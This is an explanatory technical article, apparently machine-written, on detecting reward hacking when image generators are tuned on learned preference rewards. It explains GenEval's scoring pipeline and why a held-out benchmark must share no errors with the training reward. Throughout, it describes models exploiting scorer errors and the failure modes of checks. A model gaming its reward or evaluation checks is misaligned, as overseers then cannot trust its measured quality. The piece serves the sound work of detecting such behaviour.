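# Using GenEval to test whether higher preference-reward scores in image generation reflect reward hacking

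## Learned preference rewards and how image models exploit them

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written description, called a prompt. Its main training teaches it to imitate a large collection of captioned images. Developers often then tune it to produce images that people like more. Human judges are too slow and expensive to rate every image produced during tuning, so developers use a second neural network, called a preference reward. It takes a prompt and an image and returns a score that predicts how much people would like the image. Tuning adjusts the text-to-image model to raise that score.

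A model's preference-reward score can rise while its images get worse, which researchers call reward hacking. To detect this, they also test the tuned model on a benchmark that they did not use for tuning. A common choice is GenEval, a 2023 benchmark of 553 templated prompts, which uses an object detector to check whether each image matches the objects, counts, positions and colours in its prompt.

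### From noise to image

Most image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the flow-matching version. Training mixes a real image $x_0$ with pure noise $x_1$ to get $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$. Given the mixture and the prompt, a network learns to predict $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from image to noise. To generate a picture, the sampler draws fresh noise, uses the network to predict that direction, takes a small step the opposite way and repeats. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model in that paper, uses 40 steps by default. Older diffusion models also learn to reverse a noising process, usually with a little new randomness at each step. Different starting noise gives different pictures for the same prompt, and people compare these pictures while optimisation selects among them.

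### Training a preference reward

The raw material is a prompt $c$, two images made for it, and a person's choice between them. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, gives each image a score $f(c,x)$ and assumes that the chance of a person choosing one image over another depends only on the gap between their scores. With $x_w$ for the chosen image and $x_l$ for the rejected one, training minimises

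$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(f_\theta(c,x_w) - f_\theta(c,x_l)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two images have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring image a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to the scores of all images for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score means little except in comparison with others for the same prompt. The loss also constrains scores only for images similar to those in the data, and the network extrapolates for the rest.

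Three preference rewards recur in work on image models. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses exactly this loss. Its annotators rated images for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked four to nine images per prompt, which gave 136,892 pairs. The reward model is built on BLIP, a pretrained network that relates images to text.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) introduced PickScore in *Pick-a-Pic*. They built a web app where users typed their own prompts, saw two images and picked one or declared a tie, then trained PickScore on 583,747 of these examples from 4,375 users. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, instead hired 57 contractors and collected 798,090 choices over images from nine generators, plus real photographs. They used this data to train HPSv2, which was succeeded by *HPSv3* (2025). PickScore and HPSv2 both fine-tune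 a large version of CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions. Their loss compares a softmax over the two scores with the human choice. When there is a clear winner, this loss is algebraically the same as the formula above.

Wu and colleagues ran all three on the same two test sets, and also measured how often one person's choice matched another's:

| | Human comparisons | Backbone | Accuracy, ImageReward test set | Accuracy, HPSv2 test set |
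|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 136,892 | BLIP | 65.1% | 74.0% |
| PickScore | 583,747 | CLIP ViT-H | 62.9% | 79.8% |
| HPSv2 | 798,090 | CLIP ViT-H | 65.7% | 83.3% |
| One person against another | | | 65.3% | 78.1% |

The last column overstates HPSv2's accuracy, because its training settings were chosen for their accuracy on that test set. Still, all three rewards predict a person's choice nearly as well as another person can, which makes them useful for ranking ordinary images. They also get between 17% and 37% of pairs wrong, depending on the reward and the test set. Some of these errors reflect disagreement between people, but an optimiser can exploit the rest.

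### Optimising the reward

The usual objective, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) set out in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, has two terms:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\;x\sim\pi(\cdot\mid c)}\big[r(c,x)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the image model under tuning, and $r$ is the training reward, the score that tuning maximises. The first term is the average reward of the policy's images. The second, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy's distribution of images has moved from that of the original model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and is zero when the two match. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\beta=0$ nothing limits how far the policy can move to raise the reward, and at a very large $\beta$ the policy barely changes. Staying close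 to the original model helps because the reward was learned from images that ordinary generators make. But the penalty depends only on distance, so it penalises a useful change as much as a harmful one of the same size.

Policy-gradient training treats each denoising step as an action. Liu and colleagues adapted GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method from language-model training, to flow models. The policy makes a group of images for one prompt, the reward scores each finished image, and image $i$ receives the advantage

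$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

The update makes the steps behind above-average images more probable and the steps behind the others less probable, with a limit on how far one update can go. The method needs random variation at each step, so Liu and colleagues replace the flow model's deterministic sampler with a random one that keeps the same distribution at every noise level. GRPO uses only the reward's numerical value. However, dividing by the standard deviation scales the rewards in every group to the same spread, so a group whose images differ trivially in reward changes the weights about as much as a group with one clearly better image.

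A preference reward is a differentiable network, so a developer can also compute how an image would have to change to score higher and use that gradient to update the generator's weights. Xu and colleagues introduced one such method, ReFL (reward feedback learning). ReFL runs the sampler to a randomly chosen late step, predicts the finished image directly from there, and backpropagates the score through that single step. Late steps matter because, on a 40-step schedule, ImageReward's scores separated good generations from bad ones only after about step 30. To prevent overfitting, Xu and colleagues mix in the original training loss instead of a KL penalty. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work hypothesizing that gradient methods hack more readily because they have direct access to the reward's gradients.

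Searching over the starting noise can raise the reward without changing the model's weights. The simplest method, best-of-$n$, generates $n$ images from different noise and keeps the one with the highest reward. Kirstain and colleagues did this with PickScore, also varying the wording of the prompt, and human raters preferred the selected image to the plain model's in 71.4% of comparisons. Other methods adjust the noise itself to raise the score. Both approaches change the distribution of images that reach the user, so they can exploit a reward's errors just as tuning the weights can.

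### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the training reward by exploiting its errors, while the quality its designers wanted to measure stays the same or gets worse. The training reward is a proxy for a true objective that nobody can compute. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

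Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, then cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but lower on the true reward. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. This proxy is safe only because the robot has a few fixed options. Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies may randomise freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. One should therefore assume that a learned image reward can be hacked, and measure whether a given run has hacked it.

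Measuring reward hacking requires a threshold. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking when its true reward is lower than that of the base policy. Suppose a model's images improve for a thousand training steps, then lose half that gain while the proxy reward keeps rising. The final model would not count as reward hacking under this definition, because its true reward is still higher than the base model's. For images, *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats human judgement as the true objective, so reward hacking means that reward scores increase while people find the images worse.

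A drop on another measure does not by itself show reward hacking, because the policy may be trading away something the reward was not designed to protect. HPSv2 is a clear case, because Wu and colleagues published their instructions to annotators. When one image was more attractive and of higher fidelity, or the other was badly distorted or blurred, annotators were to rank the better-looking image first even if the other followed the prompt more closely. In the guide's example for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", a clean picture of a cat with elf ears ranks above a malformed one. Annotators were to use the prompt mainly when they could not decide on looks. A policy that gains HPSv2 score but follows prompts less accurately may therefore be doing what those annotators wanted. This explanation is weaker for ImageReward, whose annotators explicitly rated alignment with the prompt.

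Under the same HPSv2 instructions, annotators should rank severely distorted images lower. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of generated images, one with visible structural artefacts and one without. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, an accuracy of 0.53. The set is small, and they built it to motivate their own reward. But if a policy produces more malformed objects as its HPS score rises, it is exploiting an error in the score, because annotators were told to penalise such distortion.

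### The gold-reward experiments

Checking one scorer with another follows a design from language model research. Earlier work had already plotted the true reward collapsing as a proxy rose, in Atari games and other settings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the effect measurable for learned preference rewards. Human labels cost too much for the many measurements they needed, so they used a model instead. This "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$, and tracked the gold score without optimising for it.

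The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, levelled off and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants ($\beta$ here is not the penalty coefficient above). In the best-of-$n$ formula the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at $d=\alpha/\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose that formula from runs with $n$ up to 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats (units of information in natural logarithms), and then tested it in advance on $n$ up to 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies and more preference data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation.

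Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the policy leaving the region that the proxy's training data covered. A cue such as answer length may track quality inside that region but not outside it. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on the proxy would still raise the gold score, though by less than the proxy score, so such noise alone does not explain the fall.

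How far a policy can safely move from its starting point depends only weakly on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence budget, and this form explained 97 to 99% of the variance. The useful budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the same law held for images, PickScore, which has about four times as much data as ImageReward, would support a budget only about 1.5 nats larger.

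The KL penalty had different effects in the language and image experiments. In the language experiments, it acted like early stopping because the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings. When Liu and colleagues rewarded an image model for rendering text correctly, accuracy rose from 59% to 93% without the penalty and to 92% with it. An automatic image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 3.66 without the penalty but stayed at 4.06 with it. Stopping early to keep that quality would have meant lower accuracy. The penalty made training longer, and occasional hacking remained for certain prompts.

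In the synthetic set-up, the gold reward is correct by definition because it produced the labels. Image researchers have no such scorer. They can plot a held-out benchmark instead, but it measures only part of what people want from a picture. Gao and colleagues also noted that two reward models may be substantially correlated, and that their design leaves out any mismatch between what labellers choose and what people want.

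### Why the training reward cannot vouch for itself

A tuned model's PickScore can rise because its images are better or because they exploit PickScore's errors. The reward is the sum $r = r^{*} + e$, where $r^{*}$ is true quality and $e$ is error. Tuning optimises only this sum, so it favours high-scoring images whether the score comes from quality or error. A rise in PickScore alone therefore can't show which explanation is correct.

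Scoring the model on new prompts does not solve this. It rules out memorisation of the training prompts, but the scorer still makes the same errors on new ones. The reward's published accuracy does not help much either. Kirstain and colleagues found that PickScore agreed with users 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human experts, but they tested it on images from generators that nobody had tuned against PickScore. A model trained for thousands of updates to increase its PickScore produces a different population of images, and the 70.5% figure does not measure the scorer's accuracy on those.

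Evidence of reward hacking has to come from a score that the model was not optimised for. When Ba and colleagues tuned a model on CLIP similarity alone, the CLIP score rose 7.3% in 400 steps, with no sign of a problem in that curve. Over the same steps, two human-preference scores fell, HPS by 2.8% and another by 4.4%. But ICT, which like CLIP reflects how well the image fits the text, rose 6.2%, so whether the run looks like reward hacking depends on which second score is used.

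## How GenEval scores an image

*GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) checks an image item by item, whereas CLIP, HPS and ICT each give one number for the whole image. Its prompts are simple enough that a program can list what each one requires. Existing vision models then check the image against that list, and the image passes only if every item is right.

### Six tasks and 553 prompts

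The prompts fall into six tasks, each with its own template:

| Task | Template | Prompts | What the image must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | a photo of a [object] | 80 | the object |
| Two object | a photo of a [object A] and a [object B] | 99 | both objects |
| Counting | a photo of [number] [object]s | 80 | exactly that many |
| Colours | a photo of a [colour] [object] | 94 | the object in that colour |
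| Position | a photo of a [object A] [relative position] a [object B] | 100 | both objects, correctly placed |
| Attribute binding | a photo of a [colour A] [object A] and a [colour B] [object B] | 100 | both objects, each in its own colour |

The object names are the 80 classes of COCO, a large set of photographs with labelled objects. Ghosh and colleagues chose them because most leading object detectors are trained on COCO. They renamed a few ambiguous classes, changing "mouse" to "computer mouse", for example. The numbers are two, three and four, and the positions are above, below, left of and right of. The ten colours are red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple, pink, brown, black and white. For each task, a script drew 100 random combinations, with some exceptions, and removed duplicates, so the number of prompts differs between tasks. The two colour tasks leave out the class "person".

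The script that writes the prompts usually makes plurals by adding an "s", so one prompt contains "four benchs". Many prompts also describe things that hardly anyone has photographed, such as a blue cow. To test how well existing images would score, Ghosh and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a huge public collection of web images, for the four that best matched each prompt. These scored 0.89 on single objects but only 0.03 on position and 0.00 on attribute binding. A generator therefore has to combine objects and colours in new ways to do well on the last two tasks.

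Each prompt comes with a machine-readable record of its requirements. For "a photo of a red umbrella and a blue couch", the record lists one red umbrella and one blue couch. For a counting prompt such as "two clocks", it requires exactly two clocks. The model being tested generates four images per prompt at its default settings, 2,212 in total, and the scorer compares each image with its prompt's record.

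### Finding the objects

Every check starts with Mask2Former, a neural network trained on COCO to detect objects and trace their outlines. For each object it finds, it returns four things:

- a class name, such as "couch"
- a confidence between 0 and 1
- a bounding box, the upright rectangle that encloses the object
- a segmentation mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object

The scorer discards detections with a confidence below 0.3. If the detector misses an object, the scorer counts it as absent, even if the model drew it well. For the single-object and two-object tasks, the scorer only checks whether the required classes were detected, and the image passes if they were.

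Counting uses a much higher threshold, 0.9. When an image contains several objects of one kind, Mask2Former tends to return extra boxes with low confidence, which inflate the count. Ghosh and colleagues tried different thresholds on images that people had labelled and measured agreement with those labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 increased kappa on the counting task from 0.37 to 0.65. Non-maximum suppression, a standard method for removing duplicate boxes, did not help. The stricter threshold can also make the scorer miss real objects. If the detector recognises one of four dogs with a confidence of only 0.8, the scorer counts three.

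Only the counting task sets an upper limit on the number of objects. An image with three books and two laptops passes for the prompt "a photo of a book and a laptop". A policy that starts adding extra objects may therefore lose points on counting while its two-object score stays the same.

### Checking position

For the position task, the scorer compares the centres of the two bounding boxes. Earlier benchmarks called one object "right of" another if its centre was further right by any amount. Ghosh and colleagues found that people do not see it that way when two objects overlap or merge, so they added a minimum distance that grows with the size of the objects. Let object A have its centre at $(x_A, y_A)$, width $w_A$ and height $h_A$, and likewise for B. With $y$ increasing down the image,

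$$x_B - x_A > c\,(w_A + w_B) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{B is right of A},$$
$$y_B - y_A > c\,(h_A + h_B) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{B is below A}.$$

The rules for "left of" and "above" mirror those for "right of" and "below", though the paper's rule for "above" has an inequality sign the wrong way round. The constant is $c = 0.1$, the value that agreed best with human annotators.

For the prompt "a photo of a horse right of a broccoli", if the broccoli's box is 100 pixels wide and the horse's is 300, the horse's centre must be more than 40 pixels to the right of the broccoli's. This minimum distance is lenient because two boxes that just touch side by side have centres 200 pixels apart, so the rule rejects only pairs that overlap heavily horizontally. Such cases are rare, and the minimum distance had little effect on overall scores.

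The rule uses only the flat image and does not account for depth. The human annotators were likewise instructed to judge left and right from the viewer's perspective.

### Checking colour

A detector trained on COCO identifies objects but not their colours, so Ghosh and colleagues use a second model, CLIP ViT-L/14, to classify colours in the two colour tasks. This model is a version of the image-and-text network described earlier.

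The scorer crops the image to the object's bounding box and uses the mask to paint every pixel outside the object grey. It then compares the crop with three text descriptions for each of the ten colours, such as "a photo of a red umbrella" and "a photo of a red object". CLIP turns the crop and each description into vectors, and the scorer averages the three description vectors for each colour. It labels the object with the colour whose average is closest to the crop's vector.

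The list of colours omits grey because grey objects often look nearly black or white, which would make the prompts ambiguous, and because the grey background then can't match any of the answers. The classifier must always pick exactly one of the ten colours, so it gives a grey elephant some other colour and a striped umbrella only one.

In attribute binding, most of CLIP's agreement with human judgements comes from the cropping and masking. When Ghosh and colleagues gave CLIP the whole image, it agreed with people no better than chance, with a kappa of 0.01. The whole image contains both objects and both colours, so CLIP has no way to tell which object's colour to classify. Cropping alone raised kappa to 0.33, masking alone to 0.47, and the two together to 0.49. Kappa between two human annotators was 0.65.

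### One prompt from image to verdict

Suppose a model makes four images for "a photo of a red umbrella and a blue couch".

In the first image, a red umbrella lies open on a blue couch. Mask2Former detects a couch with confidence 0.97, an umbrella with 0.91, a potted plant with 0.55 and a chair with 0.21. The scorer drops the low-confidence chair and ignores the plant, which is not in the record. Both required classes are present, so it checks colour next. It crops each object, replaces the other with grey, and uses CLIP to find the best colour match, which is red for the umbrella and blue for the couch. The image meets all the requirements, so it is scored as correct.

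The second image has a blue umbrella on a red couch. The detector again finds both objects, but the umbrella's crop matches blue best and the couch's crop matches red. Both labels contradict the record, so the image fails. Researchers call this error a colour swap. A scorer that compares the whole image with the whole prompt can easily miss it, because the image contains both objects and both colours named in the prompt.

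The third image has a red umbrella on a red couch. The umbrella passes, but the image fails because the couch is the wrong color. The fourth image has a blue couch but no umbrella, so it also fails.

One of the prompt's four images is correct. GenEval gives no partial credit, so the third image, with one colour wrong, scores the same as a blank image. This makes tasks with more requirements harder to pass. If a model met each of the four requirements (two objects, two colours) 90% of the time, independently, only about 66% of its images would pass.

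### From verdicts to a score

The scorer averages the verdicts within each task and then averages the six task scores with equal weight. If $z_{tij}$ is 1 when image $j$ for prompt $i$ of task $t$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and task $t$ has $N_t$ prompts, the overall score is

$$S = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}\;\frac{1}{4N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\sum_{j=1}^{4} z_{tij}.$$

This score differs slightly from the share of all images that are correct, because the tasks have different numbers of prompts. IF-XL, the best model in the 2023 paper, scores 0.61 by this formula, but pooling all its images would give about 0.59. Custom code needs to average in the same order, since the 0.02 difference is larger than the roughly 0.01 change that a new random seed typically produces.

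Equal weighting also means that the overall score can mask changes in individual task scores. If tuning lowers counting by 0.12 and raises position by 0.12, the overall score stays the same. Single-object accuracy was already 0.97 or 0.98 for every Stable Diffusion and IF model in the paper, so a sixth of the overall score hardly varied among them.

Researchers still report this score. *UniEvo-VL* (2026), which trains an image model on critiques of its own pictures, reported that Qwen-Image-2512's score rose from 0.748 to 0.818.

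### Agreement with human annotators

Mask2Former was trained on photographs and might not work on generated images, so Ghosh and colleagues ran a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They chose 100 prompts at random and took four images per prompt from each of three sources: Stable Diffusion 2.1, IF-XL and the LAION-5B search. Five people annotated each of the 1,200 images.

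The annotators first listed every object they could recognise. Then, for each object in the prompt, they recorded how many there were, their colours and how realistic they looked. For prompts with two objects, they also recorded the objects' relative position. Finally, they rated how well the image matched the caption. GenEval also checks number, colour and position, but not realism.

GenEval's verdicts matched the annotators' 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five annotators gave the same verdict, GenEval matched them 91% of the time and was wrong the other 9%.

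Ghosh and colleagues compared GenEval with CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure the similarity between an image and its prompt. To turn CLIPScore's number into a verdict, they counted an image as correct if it scored above a threshold. They used the human labels to choose the best threshold for each task, and they tested several CLIP models and used the one that agreed best with people overall.

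| Agreement with annotators | GenEval | CLIPScore | One annotator with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 95.3% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Two object | 79.9% | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Counting | 82.3% | 73.4% | 90.1% |
| Colours | 80.8% | 82.7% | 85.4% |
| Position | 82.3% | 68.2% | 79.7% |
| Attribute binding | 79.9% | 73.2% | 85.3% |
| All images | 83.4% | 79.8% | 87.8% |

GenEval does better than CLIPScore on prompts that specify a number, a position or which colour goes with which object, while CLIPScore leads on the other three tasks. The paper's text is more favourable to GenEval than these figures are. It says that GenEval also leads on two-object prompts and has a 22-point advantage on counting. That advantage matches the counting result for an older, smaller CLIP model, but the gap is 9 points against the CLIP model in the table.

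Percent agreement also overstates a scorer's accuracy when nearly all the images get the same label. Almost every single-object image was correct, so a program that always answered "correct" would agree with people very often. GenEval agreed with people 95% of the time on that task, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0. For attribute binding, this correction nearly removes the difference between the two methods, with a kappa of 0.49 for GenEval and 0.47 for CLIPScore. The evidence that GenEval matches human judgments better than CLIPScore is therefore strongest for counting and position.

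Ghosh and colleagues picked GenEval's counting threshold and position constant to agree with these same annotations, which could have inflated the measured agreement. When they chose each setting on four fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, agreement stayed at about 82% for both settings, so the inflation is probably small.

GenEval gave lower scores than human annotators did. The annotators' answers gave overall scores of 0.57 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 0.72 for IF-XL and 0.42 for the LAION-5B images, compared with 0.50, 0.61 and 0.35 from GenEval. The human scores cover only 100 of the prompts, so part of each gap may come from the choice of prompts. Both methods rank the three sources in the same order, but the improvement from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to IF-XL is 0.15 by human judgement and 0.11 by GenEval. An error that grows or shrinks as the images change would bias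 a comparison between an original model and a tuned one, because only a constant error would cancel out.

All these figures describe image sources from 2023. Agreement can change with newer generators, which is partly why *EPIC* (2026), a paper that presents a method for steering image models during generation, treats GenEval as secondary evidence.

### Known failure modes

Ghosh and colleagues looked through the cases where GenEval and people disagreed, and described three kinds of image that cause trouble.

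If an object has a hole, the detector's mask may include the hole as part of the object. The background visible through the hole then stays in the crop, and CLIP may classify the object by the background's colour. The grey paint doesn't prevent this, because it covers only pixels outside the mask.

The detector may also undercount overlapping objects of the same type by merging two of them into one box. The 0.9 threshold removes surplus boxes but cannot split a merged one.

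The third case is clip art and other simple drawings. Mask2Former was trained mostly on photographs and recognises objects less reliably in other styles. If people prefer illustrations, or the reward is higher for them, tuning on a preference reward may move a model away from photographs, although every prompt begins with "a photo of". Its GenEval score could then fall because the detector fails on the new style, even if the objects, counts and colours are as accurate as before. Looking at the failed images would usually show whether the error is in the image or in the detection.

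GenEval is also limited to COCO's object classes. It can count the people in an image but not their fingers, because COCO has no class for fingers. Ghosh and colleagues expected open-vocabulary detectors to remove this limit eventually, and designed the pipeline so that others could replace each component separately.

### What the verdict adds to a single number

The 2023 results show why a breakdown is useful. Here are three of the models, with their CLIPScores for comparison:

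| | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion XL | IF-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Two object | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Counting | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Colours | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Position | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Attribute binding | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| GenEval overall | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| CLIPScore | 36.2 | 36.7 | 36.5 |

CLIPScore barely separates Stable Diffusion XL from IF-XL. The GenEval task scores show that the two models are equally good at drawing two objects, but IF-XL is far better at counting. They also show that Stable Diffusion XL is better than Stable Diffusion 2.1 at two-object scenes and somewhat worse at counting.

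A preference reward such as PickScore has the same limitation as CLIPScore. Better lighting, fewer deformed objects and a closer fit to the prompt can all raise the score, so a higher score alone does not show which of them improved.

The GenEval code that Ghosh and colleagues released writes one line per image, recording whether the image is correct and, if not, why. The reason can be a missing object, or a count, position or colour that differs from the prompt. Collecting these reasons over many images reveals patterns in a model's errors. When IF-XL drew both objects in a position prompt, it tended to put the first one on the left, although the prompts covered all four directions evenly. Stable Diffusion 2.1 swapped colours between objects much more often than IF-XL did.

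If the attribute-binding score falls from 0.35 to 0.25 after tuning, the model could be leaving out one of the objects more often, or drawing both and mixing up their colours more often. The two-object score can help distinguish these cases, because it should usually fall in the first but can stay the same in the second.

GenEval's stated reason can also be wrong, because it describes what the detector and the classifier returned, which may differ from what the image contains. But a person can check the reason against the image. *EPIC* shows a set of images that GenEval marked as failures and a newer vision-language model judged correct, with GenEval's reason beside each one.

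## What makes a benchmark independent of the reward

A second score can expose reward hacking only if its errors differ from those of the training reward. If both scorers overrate the same images, tuning can raise both scores without improving anything. A held-out benchmark therefore has to meet four conditions:

1. Its score is not part of the training objective.
2. Its prompts, and close copies of them, are not in the tuning data.
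3. Its scorer shares no human labels, pretrained network or systematic errors with the reward.
4. Nobody used its score to choose settings or a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training).

### What the conditions rule out

A method can optimize a score without changing the model's weights. In *ReNO*, Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024) searched for starting noise that raised a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and a CLIP score. None of these four scores can then serve as a held-out check on the resulting images.

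Removing test prompts from the tuning data takes more than matching identical strings. When Liu and colleagues generated training prompts from GenEval's templates, they treated "a photo of A and B" and "a photo of B and A" as the same prompt and removed both versions. Prompts for preference tuning usually look different from GenEval's, but they can mention the same objects. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) notes that HPSv2's prompts come partly from COCO captions. GenEval takes its object names from COCO too. A caption about a couch therefore gives the policy practice at drawing couches, even though it doesn't copy a GenEval prompt.

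Choosing a checkpoint by its benchmark score inflates that score, even if training never used the benchmark. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally accurate and their GenEval scores vary across random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of the 20 scores will, on average, be about 0.019 above the true value. Rescoring the chosen checkpoint with fresh seeds removes this inflation, but it does not correct a score that is high because the checkpoint exploits an error in the scorer.

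A benchmark is also less independent if it was used to choose a method's settings. Eyring and colleagues chose to combine all four rewards after comparing the options on T2I-CompBench, another benchmark of compositional prompts, so GenEval is the more independent test of their method. The bias is probably small, since ImageReward alone scored 0.77 on T2I-CompBench's colour prompts and the full combination scored 0.78.

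### A simple model of shared errors

Let an image have true quality $q$, training reward $R = q + e_1$ and check score $G = q + e_2$. Suppose that $q$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that $q$ is independent of the errors. The two errors have covariance $c$. Now select images whose reward is $d$ standard deviations above average. Because $R$ has variance 2, their reward is $\sqrt{2}\,d \approx 1.41d$, and their expected quality and check score are

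$$\mathbb{E}[q] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q,R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}\,\sqrt{2}\,d = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71d, \qquad \mathbb{E}[G] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(G,R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}\,\sqrt{2}\,d = \frac{1+c}{\sqrt{2}}\,d.$$

If the errors are unrelated, $c=0$ and $G$ rises by $0.71d$, as much as quality does. If $c=0.8$, $G$ rises by $1.27d$, while quality still rises by $0.71d$. Keeping the best of 64 images corresponds to $d \approx 2.34$, so with $c=0.8$, quality rises by about 1.7 and $G$ by about 3.0.

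The checker's errors can also oppose the reward's. At $c=-0.5$, $G$ rises by only $0.35d$, so a real improvement looks smaller than it is.

This model describes mild selection among images that the original generator already makes. Its predicted quality keeps rising with $d$, so it cannot reproduce the collapse that Gao and colleagues measured in language models. Heavy optimisation produces new kinds of images, for which the variances and the covariance may be quite different. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), which analyses judges of language-model answers, has the same limitation. It bounds how far selection can inflate a score, but for a search that adapts to earlier scores, the bound holds only if the errors stay within the same limits at every step.

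Comparing scorers with one another cannot measure their shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding any quantity $h$ to the true quality of each image and subtracting it from every scorer's error. All the scores stay the same, so we cannot tell from them which version is true without further assumptions or an outside measurement, such as human judgement.

An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows what such a measurement adds. They generated 64 images per prompt and kept the best one. Choosing by ImageReward raised the average ImageReward score from 0.11 to 1.34, while choosing by PickScore raised it to 0.70, about half the gain. If the scores are normally distributed, the ratio of the two gains equals the correlation between the scorers, here about 0.49. A correlation near 0.5 could come from two scorers with unrelated errors, as in the model above with $c=0$, or from two that measure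 quality less well but share some of their errors. The human comparisons are more informative. People preferred PickScore's choice to the plain model's image in 72% of comparisons, and ImageReward's choice in 73%. The two selections were therefore about equally good by human judgement, although the ImageReward score rose about twice as much when ImageReward made the selection.

### Checking one preference reward with another

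Researchers often test for reward hacking by scoring the tuned model with a second preference reward. Clark and colleagues tuned a model on HPSv2 and used PickScore as an approximate measure of over-optimisation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, named this test cross-reward generalisation. They plotted the second score against the training reward to compare tuning methods at the same reward, and treated a fall or slow rise in the second score as a sign of over-optimisation. They used PickScore to check models tuned on HPSv2, HPSv2 to check models tuned on PickScore, and ImageReward to check models tuned on Aesthetic Score, which predicts how attractive an image looks. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) calls a held-out PickScore its "golden metric".

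How much such a test reveals depends on what the two scorers have in common. Clark and colleagues describe the networks behind PickScore, HPSv2 and Aesthetic Score, and *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a benchmark of prompt faithfulness, describes HPSv3's. GenEval is included for comparison:

| Scorer | Pretrained network | Human labels | Takes the prompt into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP ViT-H/14 | choices by users of a web app | yes |
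| HPSv2 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | choices by hired annotators | yes |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model | about 1 million choices | yes |
| ImageReward | BLIP | ratings and rankings by annotators | yes |
| Aesthetic Score | CLIP image encoder | ratings of single images | no |
| GenEval | Mask2Former, plus CLIP ViT-L/14 for colour | objects marked in COCO photographs | yes |

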